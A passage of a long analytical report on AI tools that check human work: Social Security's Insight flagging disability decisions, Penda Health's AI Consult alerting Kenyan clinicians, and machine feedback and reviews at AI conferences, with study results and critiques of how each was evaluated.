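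The cases may have differed too. Insight didn't work on partially favourable decisions or dismissals. If the study counted these among the cases without Insight, it was partly comparing different kinds of work.

When calculating the time saving, the appeals office removed the extra time that cases took when they needed action by two appeals judges. Agency policy requires two judges to sign a remand, so if Insight helps analysts find errors that lead to more remands, the adjustment removes some of the time that Insight adds. This may be a fair way to compare how fast analysts work, but claimants still wait through the whole delay.

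A smaller study examined two of the about 30 flags and found that their precision was above 86%. But the agency counted a flag as correct if the quality issue was present, whether or not the outcome was wrong. A decision can omit a required explanation and still reach the right result, and in 49 comments in the Inspector General's survey, respondents said that flags were not material to the case. The audit reports no recall for any of the flags. One user had found several legal errors in a decision that Insight had not flagged.

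### What the agency didn't measure

By early 2019, the agency had spent over $3.4 million on Insight. The appeals office had stopped tracking the results after those first five months because staff had to update the reports by hand. The hearings office had counted which flags came up most and how often people ran the program on drafts. They ran it 6,636 times between April and August 2018, including repeat runs on the same draft. The office hadn't recorded whether anyone changed a draft in response, or compared drafts written with and without Insight.

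The agency had justified putting Insight in hearing offices by saying that better drafts would lead to fewer remands. The SSA Office of the Inspector General found no data that could show whether this had happened. When the auditors shared their preliminary results, the agency replied that Insight couldn't guarantee a reduction, because many factors affect remands.

Insight is one of the factors that affect the remand rate. Using it on drafts should reduce remands, because judges will issue fewer faulty decisions, but using it on appeals should increase them, because analysts will notice more faults. The agency introduced both uses within about a year, so a flat remand rate could have meant either that neither worked or that both worked and their effects offset each other.

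A better measure would be the error rate in a random sample of issued decisions, reread by people who weren't using Insight. The agency could also have chosen at random which hearing offices got the tool first, since it started with only five sites. A randomised test of a live checking tool is feasible, as primary care clinics in Kenya have shown.

The auditors also found that the agency's policy office, which is responsible for keeping the agency's interpretation of disability policy consistent, had never reviewed the flags. Experts in the appeals office had compiled the policy links behind them, and other teams in that office had checked the work. A judge who misreads a rule gets only her own cases wrong, and the Appeals Council may correct her. But a flag that misstates a rule could push decision writers across the country towards the same mistake, and analysts using the same flag on appeal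 would be less likely to catch it.

The Inspector General recommended that the agency develop measures of success, decide whether to make Insight mandatory for appeals analysts, and have its policy office review the flags. The agency agreed to all three. Three years later, Glaze and colleagues reported that internal studies linked Insight to better drafts and more efficient work, but acknowledged that formal evaluations of its effect on accuracy and remands had been limited. They nevertheless concluded that Insight has "proven" that AI working with staff can do significantly better than people alone. The published figures are encouraging but don't prove this. Glaze created the tool, and a co-author had helped run the appeals office.

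Even a thorough evaluation would do little about the wide differences between disability judges. A study in the 1970s found these differences, which appeared to have subjective causes, and they persist. Two judges can read the same medical file, disagree about how long the claimant can stand, and each follow every rule in writing their decisions, so neither decision would contain an error for Insight to flag.

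### Models that move claims up the queue

The Social Security Administration also uses models to sort claims awaiting a decision. Its inventory of AI systems describes the Quick Disability Determinations process, in which a model screens new applications for claims where an award is highly likely and the medical evidence is easy to get. The agency then speeds up those claims. The model's scores are based on millions of past application forms. Another model, PATH, identifies claims likely to succeed at a hearing and refers them to judges or senior staff for priority handling.

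The appeals office built an earlier model of this type that estimated the chance of an award from basic case data. Staff didn't show the estimates to the people deciding the cases, to avoid influencing them. The model marked about 10% of cases as likely awards, although only 2.5% to 3% normally ended in a full award. Officials still found it useful for deciding which cases to handle first, since a claim wrongly moved forward would just get an ordinary decision sooner.

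These models partially automate the process by helping to determine when somebody looks at a claim, but they don't decide who gets benefits. Moving one claim forward also moves others back. If an office decides one claim a week and has ten waiting, taking the tenth claim first saves that claimant nine weeks and makes each of the other nine wait a week longer. Delay can matter as much as the result. Nearly 110,000 people who had appealed died between 2008 and 2019 before receiving a final decision.

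Reordering helps people who are probably entitled to the money and have been going without it, but its mistakes are hard to see. Someone with a rare illness may have a strong claim that doesn't resemble past awards, so the model doesn't move it up. She wins, but only after waiting months longer than she would have with a more common illness. Insight could check her decision and find no errors, because the written decision is correct.

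The same inventory lists audit models, which find the eligibility decisions most likely to be wrong, including denials, and send them for quality review. The reviewer may have to reread the whole case, whereas an Insight flag identifies a particular problem.

Checking decisions can also produce data for automating them. Insight turns written decisions into structured data that can be used in predictive models and fraud detection, according to its entry in the federal data catalogue (Social Security Administration's *INSIGHT* (2020)). Glaze and colleagues suggest that, after a period of AI-assisted work, agencies may finally have past decisions good enough to train a system that makes decisions. The flags would help remove skipped steps and contradictions from that training data, but the differences between strict and lenient judges would remain.

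### Insight in 2025 and 2026

The inventory, from January 2024 or earlier, describes Insight as software that staff use for both hearings and appeals. Evidence of later use is weaker. The data catalogue still lists the tool in 2026, but the Social Security Administration last modified the entry in March 2020.

*The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a register that an outside group rebuilt in August 2026 from the government's 2025 data, lists 33 AI systems at the agency. Nine are "high-impact", which means the agency must test them and give people a way to appeal. A companion list, *The vendor field, exactly as agencies reported it*, shows the Quick Disability Determinations model as deployed and high-impact, with an appeal process. That list covers only high-impact systems for which the agency named a vendor, so staff may still be using Insight even though it isn't listed.

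## Primary care clinics in Kenya: a background check on clinicians' notes and treatment plans

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, which together see more than 1,000 patients a day. *Clinical officers*, who have three years of training and a one-year internship, treat most of them, often with no senior colleague to ask. A program called AI Consult reads their notes and flags possible mistakes while the patient is still in the clinic. Penda has taken part in two studies that compared care with and without the program. The Social Security Administration introduced Insight, a similar tool, without comparing offices that had it with offices that didn't.

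Both studies tracked the quality of the clinicians' work and the health of their patients. AI Consult improved the clinicians' work, at least as recorded in their notes, but neither study found a clear change in the patients' health.

### A button that clinicians had to press

In the first version, launched in February 2024, the clinical officer pressed a button and chose a type of feedback to get comments from a language model. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, report that clinicians used it in only about 60% of visits. *A Mixed-Methods Evaluation of Clinician Experiences and Adoption Patterns* gives a lower figure, 21.7% of 258,106 visits between February and October 2024, though use rose from 4% to 47% over that period. The 60% figure may be from a later month.

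The same evaluation attributes part of the low use to overconfidence. Clinicians tend not to request a check when they feel sure, so an on-request tool is likely to miss the mistakes they don't suspect.

In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had physicians review 1,469 visits from mid-2024 in which clinicians had asked a model for advice. The advice followed local guidelines in 99% of the visits, but clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62%. In 115 visits, the model recommended something actively harmful, and 67 of those recommendations ended up in the final notes. In 118 visits, a risk in the clinician's original notes was gone from the final version. The system removed a risk less than twice as often as it may have added one. Copying harmful advice is a form of over-reliance, which also occurs among radiologists.

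Penda's own staff had earlier audited 100 cases and found no unsafe advice. If the true rate was near 8%, a sample of 100 would almost certainly have contained some, so the two sets of reviewers probably had different ideas of what counts as harmful.

### A check that starts by itself

Penda rebuilt the tool in January 2025. The second version works like this:

1. The clinical officer fills in part of the record, such as the diagnosis, and clicks away from it.
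2. The record system sends everything typed so far, without the patient's name, to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. Penda's instructions to the model summarise Kenyan guidelines and give examples of serious and minor problems.
3. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action.
4. Green appears as a tick. Yellow appears as a bell, which the officer can open or ignore. Red opens a pop-up that she must acknowledge before continuing.
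5. If she changes the record, the check runs again. She can also leave it as it is, even after a red alert.

Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports that Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, thought a four-month-old boy with a fever had a cold. The tool showed her a yellow alert to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She heard a murmur and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. Njeri says she finds the tool's advice helpful about half the time.

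Penda first considered running the check when the patient left for the pharmacy or the laboratory. But by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. Running the check after each field avoids this but creates far more opportunities to interrupt. During the first study, the model responded an average of 7.5 times per visit.

Setting the threshold for a red alert also took several attempts. Early versions often showed red because the patient's history was incomplete. These alerts were reasonable, but resolving them all would have required clinicians to change how they took notes, so Penda relaxed the threshold for history. It kept red alerts for missing vital signs, such as temperature and pulse, because clinicians need those to choose tests and make a diagnosis. According to Korom and colleagues, setting the threshold too low immediately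 produced too many alerts, and clinicians could begin to ignore them.

Alert fatigue can also come from programming mistakes. In testing, acknowledging one red alert triggered a check of the section the clinician was still writing. The unfinished section then produced another red alert, and the cycle repeated. Penda changed the trigger to stop this. It also added the green tick, because clinicians had been waiting to see whether an alert was coming.

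When many clinicians used the tool at once, its answers arrived too late to be useful, so engineers had to cut the average response time to under three seconds. Some clinicians also wrote their notes after the patient had collected the medicine. A faster model wouldn't have helped with this, so Penda coached them to write during the visit.

### Fewer errors in the notes

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues report a total of 39,849 visits, although their two groups add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

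The table shows results from March onwards, after clinicians had a month to get used to the tool. The error rates are calculated from the published reductions.

| | Visits with an error, no tool | Visits with an error, tool | Relative reduction (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the history | about 28% | about 19% | 32% (22% to 41%) |
| Choosing tests | about 35% | about 31% | 10% (1% to 19%) |
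| Diagnosis | about 35% | about 29% | 16% (7% to 24%) |
| Treatment | about 57% | about 49% | 13% (7% to 18%) |

An error here meant that an expert disagreed with the clinician. This was a demanding standard, since physicians found a treatment error in more than half of the visits without the tool. When two physicians rated the same visit, they agreed on whether it contained an error only somewhat more often than chance.

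The colours were a partial guide to the quality of treatment. Physicians found treatment errors in 68% of visits in which the last treatment check was red, 54% when it was yellow and 34% even when it was green. Errors in the choice of tests were unrelated to the colour.

The reductions also reflect coaching that only clinicians with the tool received, so the study measured the combined effect of the tool and the coaching. Penda ran the model invisibly for clinicians without the tool to count how many of their visits would have ended with an unresolved red alert. In the first weeks, the rate was 35% to 40% of visits in both groups, which suggests that clinicians with the tool were often missing or ignoring the alerts. Penda then appointed enthusiastic colleagues as coaches and told each clinician how her rate compared with everyone else's. The rate fell to 20% in the group with the tool and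 stayed at 40% in the other. The reduction in treatment errors was 4% in the first month, too small to distinguish from zero, and 13% afterwards.

OpenAI funded the study, selected the physician raters, took part in the analysis and employed several of the authors. The physicians were blinded, which limits how much OpenAI's involvement could have influenced their ratings, but an independent test was still needed.

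### What the clinicians learned

The first check of a section happens before the clinician has seen any feedback on it, so fewer first checks should be red if clinicians learn from the alerts. In the group with the tool, the share of visits with a red first check fell from 45% to 35% during the study. In the other group, it stayed between 45% and 50%. Changes to the model's instructions can't explain the gap, because the invisible checks in the other group used the same model.

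Korom and colleagues conclude that the tool was training clinicians to avoid common mistakes. Some clinicians agreed, and one wrote that it "sharpens my skills". But clinicians could also have learned what to write to avoid a pop-up. They were ranked on their red alerts, and their typical note grew from about 500 to 600 characters. Ratings of the notes by OpenAI's own GPT-4.1 also showed a 22% reduction in treatment errors, while physicians' ratings showed 13%. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that the gap may exist because clinicians were already adapting their notes to a language model.

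Both kinds of learning probably occurred. Taking the tool away from some clinicians and having physicians observe their consultations would help tell the two apart, since a clinician who had only learned to write longer notes wouldn't examine patients any better.

### A trial that followed the patients

The independent test began four days after the first study ended. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reported the results in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026. The trial was *cluster-randomised*, meaning the researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, rather than individual patients, to work with or without the tool. These officers saw 9,691 patients at all 16 clinics. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice for developing the tool but had no role in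 the study. Two of the paper's authors held stock options in Penda.

The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency care, and harm such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants who didn't know which group a patient was in made follow-up calls on days 3 and 14, and physicians judged the events reported in those calls.

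Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. But after adjusting for differences between clinics and between clinical officers, the researchers estimated that the tool lowered the odds of failure by 23%. The 95% confidence interval runs from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase, so the result is compatible with no effect.

The two comparisons can point in opposite directions because the groups had different shares of their patients at each clinic. Suppose that treatment fails for 1% of patients at one clinic and 4% at another, and that the tool cuts both rates by a fifth. If the group with the tool sees 1,000 patients at each clinic, treatment fails for 40 of them, or 2%. If the other group sees 1,500 at the first clinic and 500 at the second, it fails for 35, or 1.75%. The tool helps at both clinics, but the group using it has more failures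 because it saw more patients at the clinic with the higher rate. The trial's groups were uneven in a similar way. One clinic, Zimmerman, accounted for 23% of the patients in the group with the tool and 9% of the others. The adjusted figure is therefore the better one, but summaries such as "a 23% decrease in treatment failures" can mislead readers into thinking that the researchers counted fewer failures in the group with the tool, when they counted more.

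The next table shows the main results. An odds ratio above 1 means that something happened more often with the tool.

| Measure | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Experts rated the diagnosis as appropriate | 1.74 (1.28 to 2.36) |
| Experts rated the notes as comprehensive | 1.68 (1.24 to 2.27) |
| Experts rated the treatment plan as appropriate | 1.71 (1.25 to 2.34) |
| Correct use of antibiotics in patients with fever | 0.86 (0.48 to 1.55) |
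| New diagnosis of high blood pressure | 0.85 (0.67 to 1.08) |
| Diagnosis of malnutrition in young children | 0.91 (0.50 to 1.64) |
| Treatment failure within 14 days | 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08) |

The first three rows come from a review of 2,000 visits and broadly confirm the earlier study. But the tool made no detectable difference to the specific diagnoses and prescriptions in the next three rows. Spending on antibiotics did fall by about 15 cents per patient, more than the 4 cents it cost to run the model. Patients were equally satisfied in both groups. The typical consultation lasted 11 minutes with or without the tool, whereas in the earlier study clinicians with the tool took about three minutes longer.

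Six Kenyan family physicians also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They rated 92% of the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The physicians considered the clinician's choice unjustified in 716 cases (72%). In at least 289 of these, the clinician must have followed only part of the advice, because clinicians followed it fully or not at all in only 427 cases.

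The 92% figure doesn't measure the alerts' precision, because advice to measure a child's temperature again may be safe and appropriate even if the first reading was correct. The review also can't measure the tool's recall, because it covered only visits that produced a red alert.

### Why better plans might not lead to healthier patients

The simplest explanation is that the trial was too small. The researchers designed it to detect a fall in treatment failures from 2% to 1%, but few tools have an effect that large. Their best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more, which is consistent with either a useful benefit or none.

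The first study allows a rough estimate of the effect to expect. Physicians found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool, but in the trial, treatment failed for only 2% of patients seen without it. Even if every failure resulted from a treatment error, only about one error in 28 led to a failure. The tool prevented about seven treatment errors per 100 visits, which would avoid about 2.5 failures per 1,000 patients if those errors were as dangerous as the rest. Under the trial's assumptions about clustering and dropouts, detecting an effect of that size would take about 150,000 patients. Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's authors, gave Michigan Public a similar number, 139,000.

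Most errors can be harmless because many illnesses seen in primary care are *self-limiting*, meaning they go away without treatment. Alastair Denniston, another co-author, makes this point in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. A child with a cold recovers whether or not the clinician prescribes a useless antibiotic. The prescription is still a mistake because it costs money and contributes to drug resistance, but a phone call two weeks later won't reveal the mistake.

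Patients may even prefer to receive inappropriate medicines. In the first study, 7.9% of patients who received them sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. If a clinician correctly withholds an antibiotic and the patient returns still coughing, the visit can look like a failure. The study's follow-up calls showed little difference between the groups. After eight days, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of those whose clinicians didn't, but only about 39% of patients responded.

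Ignored alerts also reduced the effect. The trial added no incentives for following the tool's advice, and the first study had shown that the tool had little effect before coaching began. But better uptake would not have been enough to produce a clear result. If clinicians had prevented twice as many errors, the same rough calculation gives five fewer failures per 1,000. That is about the size of the trial's estimate, which was not distinguishable from zero.

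The most serious concern is that the tool may have improved the notes more than the care. In both studies, experts judged quality from what clinicians had written, and the tool prompts clinicians to write more. The biggest improvement in the first study was in recording the patient's history. In the trial, clinicians with the tool diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% of eligible adults, compared with 5.5% without it. That comparison included more than 5,500 people, so a large improvement would have been visible. But physicians in the first study also found fewer wrong medicines, and prescriptions are part of the care as well as the notes. The tool probably improved some decisions, but by less than the ratings of the notes suggest.

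The trial may also have understated the tool's effect. Its statistician drew new random groups in nearly the same clinics, so some officers in the group without the tool had probably used it for the previous 11 weeks. If they had learned from it, the difference between the groups would shrink.

None of these explanations rules out a large benefit for a few patients. Staff reported one death in each group during the first study. The patient who died in the group without the tool was a young adult with chest pain, for whom the invisible check had produced several red alerts. The patient who died in the other group was an infant with low oxygen levels. The tool recommended oxygen, but it's unclear whether the clinician saw the alert. Nobody can know whether acting on the alerts would have saved either patient. In the trial, 14 patients with the tool and 17 without it died or went to hospital,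 far too few to show whether the tool prevents such events.

Both studies used GPT-4o, which is much weaker than the leading models of 2026. A newer model would probably give better advice, but that would do little for a patient whose illness goes away by itself.

### Giving advice only when it is likely to help

AI Consult interrupts the clinician based on how serious a problem looks. It doesn't estimate whether that clinician is likely to be wrong. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, tested a program that makes roughly that estimate.

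Researchers asked 1,096 people, recruited online, to estimate the risk that criminal defendants would break the terms of their pretrial release. Each participant assessed 50 defendants, giving an estimate before seeing any advice from a program that predicted the same risk. In one group, a second program compared the participant's estimate with the advice and showed the advice only if it was likely to be more accurate. This second program had been trained on 6,250 estimates by earlier participants. Other groups saw the advice always, never, or at random. A final group saw it exactly when it was better than the participant's estimate, which is possible only in an experiment where the outcomes are already known.

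| Advice shown | Accuracy score (1 is perfect) | Advice adopted exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 | n/a |
| At random | 0.755 | 68% |
| Always | 0.770 | 31% |
| When likely to help | 0.781 | 74% |
| Exactly when it was better | 0.825 | 72% |

The score is one minus the squared error, averaged over all estimates. The program alone scored about 0.80. Selective advice beat constant advice by a small margin, although it appeared in only 37% of cases. The second program was right about whether to show the advice 74% of the time, and the last row shows how much higher accuracy would be if it were always right.

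Participants were also more likely to adopt advice when they saw it less often, even within the group that received it at random. Noti and Chen call this the scarcity effect. It supports Penda's decision to reserve pop-ups for serious problems, but people may also accept a rare flag too readily when it is wrong.

Constant advice also made participants imitate the program. The program never predicted a risk of zero, and people who always saw its advice almost stopped predicting zero. People who never saw the advice predicted zero in 10.5% of cases and were more accurate than usual when they did. Those who received selective advice still made these more accurate predictions of zero. In every group that saw advice, participants' first estimates moved closer to the program's standard, but this made them only slightly more accurate about what defendants actually did. The fall in first-time red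 alerts at Penda is similarly ambiguous, because clinicians could come to agree with the model more often without treating patients much better.

Selective advice scored higher overall, but participants who received it missed more of the defendants who broke their terms. If an estimate above 30% counts as high risk, they missed 51% of these defendants, compared with 42% under constant advice. They wrongly labelled fewer of the other defendants as high risk, 23% compared with 38%. A clinic that most wants to avoid missing a serious illness might therefore prefer constant advice.

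The participants in the experiment were not judges, and their wrong estimates harmed nobody. Applying the method in a clinic would require records of which of the clinicians' decisions turned out to be wrong. The experiment had a known outcome for every defendant, but at Penda, physicians reading the same notes often disagreed about whether there had been an error.

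## Peer review at AI conferences: feedback to referees and machine-written reviews

Researchers who judge the same paper often disagree, as did the physicians who read the same clinical notes in Kenya. In 2014, two independent committees at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS judged the same papers and reached different decisions on about a quarter of them.

In computer science, conferences publish full papers, and acceptance by a conference can matter as much as acceptance by a journal. Several volunteer *referees* review and score each paper. An *area chair* reads the reviews and recommends a decision, and *programme chairs* run the process. Submissions are growing faster than the supply of experienced referees. ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, received 11,603 papers for 2025, 61% more than the year before. Authors complain of short reviews that call a paper "not novel" without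 naming any earlier work.

ICLR responded with a program that checked the referees' reviews and commented on them. AAAI, a general AI conference, had a program assess every paper again and write its own review.

### Five model calls and four tests

Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, describe ICLR's program, the Review Feedback Agent. It looked for three faults in a review: vague or unjustified criticism, questions or complaints that the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. An hour after a referee submitted a review, the agent received its text and the text of the paper, but not the referee's scores. It then made five calls to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 language model from Anthropic:

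1. One call listed the faulty comments and suggested how to improve each.
2. A parallel call did the same, to get a wider range of suggestions.
3. The third call merged the two lists and removed duplicates.
4. The fourth call corrected errors, checked that any quotation appeared word for word in the paper, and deleted trivial suggestions.
5. The last call arranged the result as pairs of comments and suggestions.

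A language model then applied four tests. The feedback had to address the referee and not the authors, add something to the original comment, do more than praise the referee, and have the right format. If it failed, the whole chain ran once more, and if it failed again, the referee received no feedback. None of these tests checked whether a suggestion was true, so accuracy depended mostly on the fourth call.

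Only the referee and the programme chairs could see the feedback, and the referee was free to ignore it. One referee asked, "How is the performance on Llama?", referring to a family of language models. The feedback pointed to a table with results for Llama 2, and the referee changed the question to ask about Llama 3 on a particular dataset.

Such corrections were rare. The agent was instructed to comment on a misunderstanding only when it was certain and could quote the relevant passage, so the vast majority of its suggestions concerned vagueness. This restriction probably spared referees many false alarms, but a referee's misreading of a paper is more likely to cause a wrong decision than a vague comment is.

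### What the referees did with the feedback

Before reviewing began, the researchers randomly divided the papers into three equal groups, in which none, half or all of the reviews would get feedback. This put 22,467 reviews in the feedback group and 22,364 in the control group. The agent made no suggestions for 2,692 of the reviews in the feedback group, and its suggestions for another 829 failed the tests. The remaining 18,946 received feedback.

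Referees updated 26.6% of the reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4% of the control reviews. The 26.6% excludes reviews that were already good, while the control group includes them, so the comparison is slightly unfair. But even if referees changed none of the excluded reviews, they updated 22.4% of the whole feedback group, so the feedback raised the rate by at least 13 percentage points.

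Thakkar and colleagues estimate that referees adopted 12,222 of the agent's 69,836 suggestions, or about 17.5%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same model that wrote the suggestions, counted the adoptions by comparing the old and new versions of each review. When the researchers labelled 222 suggestions by hand, they counted 132 as adopted, while the model counted 143. Scaling the total by that ratio gives about 11,300. But the researchers later attributed ten of the 15 disagreements to their own labelling mistakes, so the true figure may be closer to the original estimate.

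It is harder to know how many of these changes the feedback caused, because a referee who was going to add a reference anyway would count as having adopted a suggestion to add one. Penda faced a similar problem in its clinics and ran its tool invisibly for the control group. Doing the same at ICLR would have shown how many of the suggested changes referees make without seeing the suggestions.

Two AI researchers also compared reviews before and after revision, without knowing which version was which, and preferred the revised version in 89 of 100 pairs. All 100 came from referees who had received three or four suggestions and adopted more than 60% of them, whereas most referees who received feedback changed nothing. The judges may also have been responding to length, since updated reviews grew by an average of 80 words. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026)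 cites an experiment at NeurIPS 2022 in which people gave higher ratings to reviews that had been lengthened without adding useful information. It would have helped if the same judges had also compared revisions that control referees made on their own.

Some referees saw little point in the feedback. In *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 referees and interviewed nine. In the survey, 78% said they had intended to revise and 57% said they had done so. That 57% is more than twice the revision rate in the experiment, so these referees weren't typical. More experienced referees were less likely to revise. Some who didn't revise found the suggestions redundant or only about wording. One who did revise reported "Some language changes, but not my decisions".

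### Whether an unchanged acceptance rate is a success

ICLR accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one review in the feedback group and 30.8% of the rest, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference, calculated from the group sizes, runs from -0.3 to 3.3 percentage points. The feedback may have had no effect on acceptance, but the experiment can't rule out an increase of three points.

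According to ICLR's *Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality*, the agent was meant to improve the discussion between authors and referees, not to argue for or against papers. By that standard, a stable acceptance rate is a good result. Authors wrote 6% longer replies to reviews in the feedback group, and referees' answers were 5.5% longer. These are process measures, and longer replies could mean a better discussion or just more work.

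The acceptance rate is also a very poor measure of whether the right papers got in. Suppose a conference accepts 32 of 100 papers, and eight of those are worse than eight that it rejects. If clearer reviews help area chairs replace four of the worse papers with four of the better ones, the conference makes eight better decisions but still accepts 32 papers, the same number as if the reviews had made no difference.

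The result is decent evidence that the feedback didn't make referees much harsher or more lenient, but it isn't evidence about whether decisions got better or worse. A better test would repeat the 2014 NeurIPS experiment and give the feedback to both committees for half of the papers. If clearer reviews make a paper's merits easier to see, the committees should disagree less often about those papers, although both could still make the same mistake.

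### A machine-written review of every paper

*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes the AAAI-26 pilot, which ran in late 2025. Each of the 22,977 papers in full review received one clearly labelled machine review alongside at least two human ones. The system examined each paper in five stages, covering its story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It could search the web for related work and run code to check the mathematics. It then drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it. Generating all the reviews took less than a day, and OpenAI covered the cost of under a dollar per paper.

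A machine review listed strengths and weaknesses but gave no score or recommendation, and it didn't replace a human referee. AAAI told referees that only people would decide which papers advanced to the second phase, but senior committee members and area chairs could use the machine review when deciding. Authors could reply to the machine review only if their paper advanced, so a false criticism could contribute to a paper's rejection before its authors had seen it.

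To test the system, the researchers had a language model plant 783 errors in papers published at the previous year's conference. Another model judged whether the reviews identified the errors. The table compares the full system with a single request to a model to review the paper.

| Type of planted error | Found by single request | Found by full system |
|---|---|---|
| Story | 35% | 67% |
| Presentation | 42% | 57% |
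| Evaluations | 52% | 75% |
| Correctness | 61% | 76% |
| Significance | 26% | 45% |
| All | 43% | 64% |

These figures measure what share of the planted errors the reviews caught, not how often the reviews criticised something that was fine. A language model may also find errors planted by another model easier to spot than the mistakes researchers make by accident. No human referees took the same test, though they might not have done well. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which only one of 79 human reviews caught an inserted flaw.

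AAAI also asked authors, referees and committee members to rate the reviews. Of the 5,834 responses, each about a single review, 2,009 rated machine reviews and 3,825 rated human ones. On a scale from −2 to 2, machine reviews scored 0.67 higher than human ones for identifying technical errors and 0.61 higher for raising points that people hadn't considered. But respondents also thought machine reviews were more likely to dwell on minor issues and to contain technical errors. 54% found the machine reviews useful and 20% didn't. Participation was voluntary, and respondents knew which reviews came from a machine.

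Among referees and committee members, 47% said the machine review had found something a person would have struggled to catch, and 49% said it had missed something a person would probably have noticed. The most common complaint in the written comments was poor judgement of a paper's novelty and importance, which fits the system's low score for errors of significance.

In the survey, 13.8% of referees and committee members said the machine review had changed their evaluation of the paper, while 55.6% said it hadn't. If that rate is typical and referees are influenced independently, the machine review would change the evaluation of at least one of two referees on about a quarter of papers. The survey can't show whether those changes were improvements. Every paper received a machine review, so there was no control group for comparing the final decisions.

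### Why a second opinion on the paper can sway a decision more

Suppose an area chair has one favourable and one hostile review, and thinks there is a 50% chance that the paper's main proof is wrong. ICLR's agent might prompt the hostile referee to specify which step fails. The chair could then check that step, but would not have received a new opinion on whether the proof is right. If the referee ignored the suggestion, the chair would never see it. A claim in a machine-written review that the proof fails, however, goes directly to the chair as new evidence.

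How much weight that claim deserves depends on the system's false-alarm rate. Suppose the system objects to 76% of faulty proofs, the rate at which it caught planted correctness errors in AAAI's test, and to 20% of sound ones. Its claim should then raise the chair's estimate that a proof is faulty from 50% to 79%. If it objects to 60% of sound proofs, the estimate should rise only to 56%. AAAI's test didn't measure the false-alarm rate, so it gives chairs little help in deciding how much to trust a criticism.

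Leaving out the score reduces this influence but doesn't remove it, because a chair can easily read a list of serious weaknesses as advice to reject. Using one system for every paper also repeats any bias across the whole conference, whereas the individual biases of thousands of referees partly cancel out. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (Zhu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, on 1,441 papers from earlier conferences. Its ratings were too high for the papers that human referees had rated lowest, and its reviews focused more on experimental rigour and less on novelty than the human reviews did.

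A second opinion is nonetheless worth having, because it can find errors that a check on the referee's wording would miss. ICLR's agent usually wouldn't flag a review that is polite and specific but wrong, just as Insight doesn't flag a disability decision that follows every rule but misjudges the claimant. To find that kind of error, a person or a machine has to read the paper again. A conference could limit the risk by showing the machine review to referees only after they have submitted their own, and by letting authors answer it before anyone makes a decision.

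The two kinds of check can overlap. ICLR designed its agent to improve referees' existing points, not to add new ones. But when one referee complained that a paper had tested its method on too few visual tasks, the agent suggested two example questions for the authors. The referee pasted both into the review word for word, so the authors had to answer questions that a program had written.

### Later trials in 2026

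A tool called REVAS keeps more strictly to the referee's work, because it is not given the paper. ACL Rolling Review's *Using the REVAS review assistant tool in the ARR-May cycle* (2026) describes how referees for language technology conferences can paste in the weaknesses section of a draft review and get comments on it. By May, REVAS checked for ten common bad habits, such as dismissing a method because it is too simple. In an early trial with 120 reviews, it flagged 209 comments. The reviews improved after editing, but REVAS itself measured the improvement. ACL Rolling Review also plans to examine whether authors report fewer problems with the reviews they receive, which would be a more independent test.

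ICML, another major machine-learning conference, tested two rules on referees' use of language models. Kim and colleagues studied papers whose authors allowed referees to use the models to understand the paper and polish their reviews, but not to judge the paper. They randomly moved 1,686 of these papers to referees who had to work without language models, and left 15,191 under the permissive rule. ICML accepted 27.0% of the papers under the ban and 26.5% of the others, and average scores were almost identical. Reviews under the permissive rule were 7% longer, and area chairs rated them slightly higher, but adjusting for length halved the difference in ratings.

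This suggests that the choice of rule matters little for decisions. AI help itself may still matter, because referees under the ban also wrote some of the reviews in the permissive group, and many referees broke the rules. In an anonymous survey, 22.5% of those under the ban admitted using a language model, and 36.5% of those allowed limited help reported a prohibited use. An earlier analysis of ICLR reviews, cited by Zhu and colleagues, found that AI-assisted reviews gave higher scores than other reviews of the same paper. That analysis wasn't randomised, so the referees who used AI may have been more generous to begin with.

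NeurIPS is running a more direct comparison in 2026. It randomly assigns participating referees, separately for each paper, to work alone, to consult a language model freely, or to consult one with structured guidance. Area chairs then assess the reviews without knowing which method the referee used.

Other trials keep machine feedback from the people who decide on papers. EMNLP, a conference on language technology, shows machine reviews only to authors, and only after they have had the chance to reply to the human reviews. NeurIPS also offers authors feedback from a Google tool that referees and chairs can't see. Authors can use the feedback to fix a paper, and a false criticism may waste their time but can't affect the decision on their paper.

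### Authors who write for the machine

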